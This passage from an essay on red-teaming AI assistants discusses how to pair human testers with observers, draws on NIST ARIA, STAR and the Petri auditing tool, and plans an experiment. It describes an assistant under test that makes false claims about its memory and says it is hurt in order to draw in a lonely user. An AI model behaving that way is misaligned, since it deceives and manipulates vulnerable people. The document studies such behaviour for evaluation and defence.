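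Weidinger and colleagues also chose readers for what they knew. When a tester had tried to elicit hate speech about a group, readers from that group judged the rule broken in 50 percent of cases, and other readers in 41 percent. For stereotypes the figures were 44 and 41 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The higher figure for hate speech isn't necessarily more accurate, but it suggests that a team should look for more than detachment in a reader. For example, a company testing its assistant on lonely people might want some readers who have been lonely.

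The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) divided the work in a similar way for a pilot of its ARIA programme, which assesses the risks and impacts of AI. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications. Red teamers tried to make the applications fail, and field testers used them as ordinary people would. In one scenario, the red teamers tried to extract plot twists from a television guide, as a stand-in for private or dangerous information. NIST assigned a separate group of assessors to annotate and evaluate the outputs. Its training slides for these assessors include feedback, calibration and a quality check.

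Seven annotators labeled 508 conversations and the red teamers filled in a questionnaire, so NIST (2025) could calculate one risk score from the annotators' labels and another from the red teamers' answers. In the three examples it gives, the annotators' scores were higher: 3.5 against 2.2, 3.8 against 3.3, and 3.7 against 3.1, out of 10. This doesn't show that the annotators noticed more, because the two groups answered different questions and the red teamers' score combined only two items (how many attacks had worked and how relevant the information was).

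Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) ran a red-teaming challenge across nine countries and languages. IMDA (2025) credits annotators as well as red teamers with making it possible.

In automated audits, AI models do both jobs. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) explains that Petri, a tool from Anthropic, uses three models. The auditor invents a situation and plays everything in it, including the user. The target, the model under test, responds, and a judge then grades the transcript. According to *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), the auditor starts from a short instruction (Petri 2.0 came with 181) and can normally return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. Petri's auditor can therefore routinely go back and ask the assistant more bluntly about its memory, which nobody did in Ruth's session.

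Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires organisations that use certain remote biometric identification systems, such as face recognition, to have at least two competent people separately verify a match before acting on it. One of them can be the person operating the system, and the Act allows exceptions for some police, border and asylum work. The rule was originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to December 2027 at the latest. It doesn't apply to red teaming, though separate verification would suit a red team's protocol too.

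### A protocol in eight steps

None of these arrangements combines an engaged interlocutor with a detached observer in the way that the evidence on lie detection, therapy and double-checking suggests. The protocol below tries to do so, and the table shows what kind of support each step has. Any experiments mentioned in the table tested something other than red teaming.

| Step | Main support |
|---|---|
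| 1. The interlocutor writes down her intentions | Inference |
| 2. The team limits the session's length and collects interim ratings | Inference for the limit; one lie-detection experiment for interim ratings |
| 3. The team decides whether the observer may send prompts | Clinical custom |
| 4. One named person can stop the session | Inference |
| 5. Both people rate the session before they talk | Experiments on visual inspection; practice in clinical research |
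| 6. They discuss disagreements and keep a record | Clinical and red-team custom |
| 7. A later reader judges the log without knowing either verdict | Inference from experiments |
| 8. People rotate between roles and partners | Inference; custom in social work |

### Before the session

Ruth starts by writing down what she plans to ask and when she would give up. NIST used a questionnaire to ask red teamers afterwards whether they had begun with a strategy and whether they had changed it. Since people tend to justify what they have already done, it would be better to ask about the strategy beforehand and the changes afterwards.

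The wording of Ruth's brief may affect what she finds. The review of 228 works also reports an experiment in which the same AI attacker made 22,500 attacks under different instructions. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions gave examples of harm, and less often when they defined it. The instructions came from five templates that differed in several ways at once, so the definitions may not have caused the lower success rate. People may also respond differently than an AI does. Still, a cautious team could put examples in Ruth's brief and leave the definitions for the rating form. It should also keep the brief with the results, because anyone interpreting what she didn't find needs to know what she was looking for.

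Before the session, the team also needs to choose a rule for combining the two ratings. Otherwise it may be tempted to pick the rule that gives the result it wants.

### During the session

The exercises in the review lasted from thirty minutes to two weeks. Weidinger and colleagues suggested 10 to 15 turns per conversation, and testers averaged about 16. Nothing in this literature shows which length is best. Ruth's assistant gave its first compliment after about forty minutes, so a half-hour session would have missed it. Two hours with a pause every thirty minutes seems a reasonable starting point for testing emotional dependence, though a test of plain facts could be much shorter. If Ruth wants to go on, she or a colleague can resume the saved conversation another day.

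At each pause, Tomas writes down a provisional rating. In Granhag and Stromwall's experiment with repeated interrogations, observers improved when they gave a verdict after the first interrogation as well as at the end. It is less clear whether Ruth should do the same. Answering a question about honesty every half hour would remind her to be suspicious, and a lonely user gets no such reminder. The reminder is useful if the company mainly wants to catch false statements, but if it wants to know how strongly the assistant draws people in, she should probably rate the session only at the end.

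The same distinction helps decide whether Tomas should send prompts. Supervisors have long used prompts, but mainly to teach and to protect clients. A prompt such as "ask again about tomorrow" may expose a false answer, but it also makes the session less like one Martin would have alone.

A team can use both silence and prompts if it runs the session in two parts. Tomas first stays silent until Ruth has finished and both have written their ratings. They then return to the points where he would have intervened and try his questions there, as Petri's auditor does when it goes back to an earlier point in a conversation. The team should report the two parts separately, because the first shows what happened to one person without help and the second shows what the assistant would have said to a more persistent person. If the team can't save and restore the conversation, it has to choose in advance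 between silence and prompts, and it should log the time and wording of any prompt.

Somebody also needs the authority to end the session. Tomas is the obvious choice if he is observing live, because he can see the conversation without taking part in it. If the observer only reads transcripts, the team could name a colleague for Ruth to call. The brief should state the grounds for stopping, such as visible distress or a request from Ruth, which she shouldn't have to justify. Srinivasan and colleagues found that AI coding teams did better on safety with a named lead who could change the whole system, but that is only weak evidence that a person watching a chat would have the same effect. Ruth may find it easier to stop if she doesn't have to make the decision alone.

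### After the session

Ruth and Tomas now complete the same form without talking. Each gives a rating and a confidence level, and marks the passage that mattered most. Ruth adds what the conversation felt like and where she departed from her plan. Tomas reads her additions only after he has submitted his own form, and records any change of mind as a second rating. Cymek's experiment supports this separation, because inspectors spent less time on each image when they could see marks they believed were a partner's.

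They then discuss the differences. Weidinger and colleagues found that some disagreements came from different readings of the instructions, such as whether a fictional story containing a stereotype counts as promoting it. Some annotators also blamed the tester for tricking the chatbot into breaking a rule. Ruth might similarly say that Martin pushed the assistant into a vague answer by sounding fragile. If so, she and Tomas disagree about how the assistant should treat a fragile user, and reading the log again won't settle it. The company has to decide how it should and rewrite the form. If they disagree about a fact, the specification or a rerun may settle it. If the wording affected them differently, the team should report both reactions.

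Agreeing on a standard can change the totals considerably. Before calibration, ARIA's annotators answered "yes" to the question about broken guardrails in 185 of 630 definite answers, or 29 percent. In the calibrated results, 49 of 267 answers were "yes", or 18 percent. The smaller set may have contained different conversations, so calibration may not explain the whole drop. A team that changes its definitions halfway through should still re-rate the earlier sessions before comparing them with later ones.

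A third person then reads the log. In *STAR*, the arbitrator saw both annotators' reasons, and most arbitrators agreed partly with each side. Seeing both sets of reasons helps an arbitrator weigh them, but it is a poor way to find a mistake that both people made. Kennedy and colleagues mention insufficient blinding among the criticisms of in-house red teaming. The third person should therefore get the log, the specification and the form, but not the first two people's verdicts. The third person also shouldn't know whether the first two disagreed, so the team needs to mix the disputed logs with a random sample of undisputed ones. Weidinger and colleagues promised their arbitrators that neither annotator would learn the decision, and the same promise would make it easier for the third person to contradict a senior colleague.

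Whoever reviews a conversation later needs to see all of it. *Red Teaming Generative AI in Classrooms and Beyond* (Weedon, Skeadas and Amos, 2025) describes a workshop in which one participant played a person with depression and asked a chatbot for the tallest buildings in New York, and the chatbot listed some landmarks. Someone who saw only the last question and answer would find nothing wrong with them.

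Finally, Ruth and Tomas should sometimes swap roles and work with other people. If they always work together, they may start to overlook the same things. If Ruth always tests the same assistant, the team can't tell whether a result comes from her habits or from the assistant. Pairs need time to learn to work together, so the team might change partners every few weeks instead of every session. Of the 313 people in *STAR*, at least 198 both tested the chatbot and annotated conversations, and nobody saw the same conversation twice. So rotation is practical even in a large exercise, although Weidinger and colleagues didn't test whether it made people more accurate.

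### Live observation or delayed reading

*STAR* gives some idea of how long a second judgment takes. Participants spent 1,614 hours on red teaming and 1,622 on annotation across 8,360 conversations, or about 11.6 minutes per conversation for each task. But each conversation had at least two annotators, so a single reading took less than six minutes on average, about half as long as the red teaming. If the same ratio held for a two-hour session, reading the transcript would take about an hour, while watching live would take the full two. Reading Ruth's log closely might take longer, since slow changes in tone are harder to spot than a broken rule.

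| | Live observer | Transcript reader |
|---|---|---|
| Time for a two-hour session | Two hours | Perhaps one hour |
| Can suggest questions | Yes | Only for a rerun |
| Can stop the session | Yes | No |
| Can go back over earlier passages | With difficulty until the session ends | Yes |
| Can be assigned after the team knows which sessions look interesting | No | Yes |
| May affect how the tester behaves | Yes | Yes, if she expects a reader |

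For twenty two-hour sessions, live observation would take Tomas forty hours. Reading every log would take about twenty, and reading a random half about ten. In the trials of supervision, live and delayed feedback differed little for teaching, so the only reason to spend the extra hours is that a live observer can change or stop a session. Live observation is therefore most worthwhile for distressing subjects, new testers and models that the team can't run again from a saved point. For most other sessions, Tomas can probably read the logs afterward.

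### When one person is enough

One tester can usually judge a fault that is easy to recognise and check. NIST's questionnaire includes a question about how often it was obvious that an attack had succeeded. Testers could answer more than 75 percent of the time, between 25 and 75 percent, or less than 25 percent. A team could ask this in a pilot and assign a second judge only where testers choose one of the lower two answers. Some testers will be wrong about what is obvious, so the team should still have somebody else read a few of the remaining logs.

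A single tester also avoids some of the problems of judging while talking if she has the specification, works from a list of questions and rereads the log the next morning. This costs about as much as using a transcript reader. It won't help if she still wants to excuse the assistant when she rereads the log, so it works better for checking claims about memory than for judging whether the assistant has been too affectionate.

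### When an AI observer can serve

An AI judge can read every log without tiring. Petri's judge can score 38 aspects of behaviour by default. According to *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026), Petri's developers meant it to find behaviour quickly for people to review, and they reported that its absolute scores were unstable but its relative scores were informative. A team could therefore use such a judge to check whether this month's assistant is more evasive than last month's, but not to certify that either is honest enough.

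On a general measure of how concerning a model's behaviour was, the AI judge scored above 0.99 at telling the contrasting targets apart, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Most of the variation came from the target and little from the choice of auditor or judge. The results became stable after about ten runs. Other measures failed, some because they had nothing to do with safety and some because the behaviour never appeared. A team should test an AI judge on each question it wants answered, because success on one may not carry over to the others.

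*Audit tools of the trade* reports that what an automated auditor elicits can depend on the context it receives. If a team gives the auditor new examples when it tests a new model, a change in the score could come from the examples. The team should use the same examples for the old and new models, or run both models with both sets.

An AI observer could also help with simple counting during a live session, for example by alerting Tomas when a direct question has gone unanswered twice. It seems less suitable as the only judge of emotional pressure, because people often disagree about what counts as persuasion, which makes it hard to check whether an AI judge is right. For those questions, it could choose which logs people read, provided they also read a random sample of the rest.

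AI can replace the interlocutor as well. In *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support*, Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues (2026) ran 369 sessions in which simulated patients talked to six AI systems acting as therapists. The software tracked each patient's hopelessness and confidence throughout each session. Steenstra and colleagues argue that human testers can't reveal the most serious harms of therapy, because a tester who only plays a patient isn't affected as a patient would be.

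This is a fair objection to relying on Ruth. She logs off after two hours and has colleagues to talk to, whereas Martin might come back every evening for months. But a simulated patient's hopelessness is a number that the researchers' model produces, and it too needs checking against real people. Simulation makes it easy to try many kinds of patient over many sessions, but it gives no direct evidence that an actual person would become more hopeless.

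### Protecting the people in both roles

Pendse and colleagues are concerned about testers because they help to create disturbing material. They cite research in which US veterans who had killed in war had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress, even after allowing for how much violence they had been exposed to. Killing in war is a distant comparison to typing to a chatbot, and the paper offers no new measurements, but it does give a reason to expect that the interlocutor's role is harder than the observer's.

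Observers will probably feel some distress too. Pendse and colleagues also cite a survey of 188 content moderators, who mostly review material that others have made. Of these moderators, 93 percent had moderate to severe distress, and those exposed more often had more of it. We can't infer from the survey how a red-team observer would feel, since moderators may see thousands of images a day and Tomas might read two conversations. Still, it would be unwise to treat watching as a rest from talking. If Ruth spends Monday extracting violent stories and Tuesday reading the ones Tomas extracted, she is exposed on both days. Limits on distressing work should count both roles together.

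A silent observer may also suffer moral injury, the guilt and shame that can follow a serious breach of one's values. One definition includes witnessing such a breach or failing to prevent it. Tomas could watch Ruth become upset while the protocol required him to stay silent. He should therefore be able to stop the session even when he isn't allowed to send prompts.

Many of the remedies Pendse and colleagues suggest come from other professions. Actors "de-role" after a performance by doing something that separates them from the character, and they debrief by talking with others about how the part felt. Ruth could use a separate computer profile for Martin and close it when she finishes. Managers vary social workers' caseloads, and a red team could similarly alternate distressing subjects with milder ones. These practices are customs, and nobody has shown that they protect red teamers.

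Among content moderators, talking to colleagues was associated with lower distress, but using mental health services was not. The most distressed people may be the most likely to seek help, so this doesn't show that the services failed. Moderators also feared that counsellors would report them to their employer. A red team should therefore keep conversations about distress separate from the recorded discussion of the verdicts. Both people can usually fill in their forms before they talk, which takes a few minutes and keeps the ratings independent. If Ruth is badly upset, the form should wait.

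The debriefing should include Tomas too. Pendse and colleagues cite research in which people felt worse about themselves the better they became at red teaming. A company that praises testers only for the harmful output they elicit may make this worse, and the observer who confirmed the result might feel the same way.

### The missing experiment

No study has yet compared these ways of staffing a red team on sessions where the right answer is known. Researchers could build one on the faulty and fault-free versions of an assistant proposed earlier, and assign sessions at random to four arrangements:

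1. One tester, who rereads her own log before giving a final verdict.
2. A tester and a silent live observer.
3. A tester and a live observer who may send prompts.
4. A tester and a transcript reader.

The first arrangement is there to make the comparison fair. If the researchers compared pairs with a tester who gave her verdict immediately, any advantage for the pairs might come from the extra time spent on the log. Half the sessions in each arrangement would use a manipulative assistant, and the participants wouldn't know the proportion.

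Bond and DePaulo's averages imply that conversation partners catch 37 percent of lies and onlookers 49 percent. Suppose the researchers want an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of that size between two arrangements, with the usual 5 percent risk of a false positive. The average of the two rates is 43 percent, so the number of manipulative sessions needed in each arrangement is:

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.43 × 0.57) + 0.84 × √(0.37 × 0.63 + 0.49 × 0.51)]² / (0.49 − 0.37)² ≈ 266

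Here 1.96 corresponds to the 5 percent risk and 0.84 to the 80 percent chance. The formula treats the proportions as if they varied smoothly, although sessions come in whole numbers. The standard correction for this is:

(266 / 4) × [1 + √(1 + 4 / (266 × 0.12))]² ≈ 282

So each arrangement needs about 280 manipulative sessions, plus honest ones to measure false alarms. With 280 of each kind, the difference in discrimination (d′) between two arrangements would have a standard error of about 0.15. The study could then reliably detect a gap of about 0.43 (2.8 standard errors). For an unbiased judge, that is roughly the difference between being right 52 percent of the time and 61 percent.

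The gap in d′ between partners and onlookers in the lie-detection averages was 0.09. Detecting it would take more than 6,000 sessions of each kind in each arrangement. A gap that size would improve an unbiased judge's accuracy by only about two percentage points, so a company could reasonably decide it isn't worth a second salary.

The researchers would also have to measure drawing out the manipulation separately from recognising it. An assistant instructed to claim that it is hurt may never do so if the tester doesn't press it. Suppose testers working alone draw out the manipulation in 60 percent of sessions with a manipulative assistant and recognise it in 60 percent of those, catching 36 percent overall. If prompts raised the first figure to 80 percent and left the second unchanged, the total would be 48 percent. That increase is almost the whole difference the researchers are looking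 for, and it would have come from better questions, not better judgment. A separate panel that knew the assistant's hidden instructions should therefore mark where the manipulation appeared, before seeing anyone's verdict.

Sessions by the same tester tend to resemble one another, so each provides less information. If every tester or pair did ten sessions, and 5 percent of the variation came from differences between testers or pairs, the sample would need to be 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45 times as large. Each arrangement would then need about 406 manipulative sessions and 406 honest ones.

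If each session took half an hour and the second look another half hour, the four arrangements would need about 3,250 hours of staff time. *STAR* used 3,236 hours, so a large developer could run the experiment. Comparing all four arrangements would require a larger sample, so the researchers should name one main comparison in advance. The most useful comparison would be between the tester who rereads her own log and the tester who has a transcript reader, since these are the cheapest options and many companies could adopt either.

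Half-hour sessions would be too short to catch what happened to Ruth, whose assistant took more than an hour to claim that it was hurt. The researchers could start some sessions from a saved hour-long conversation, but the tester would have read that first hour rather than taken part in it. They could run a smaller set of full two-hour sessions to check whether this difference matters.
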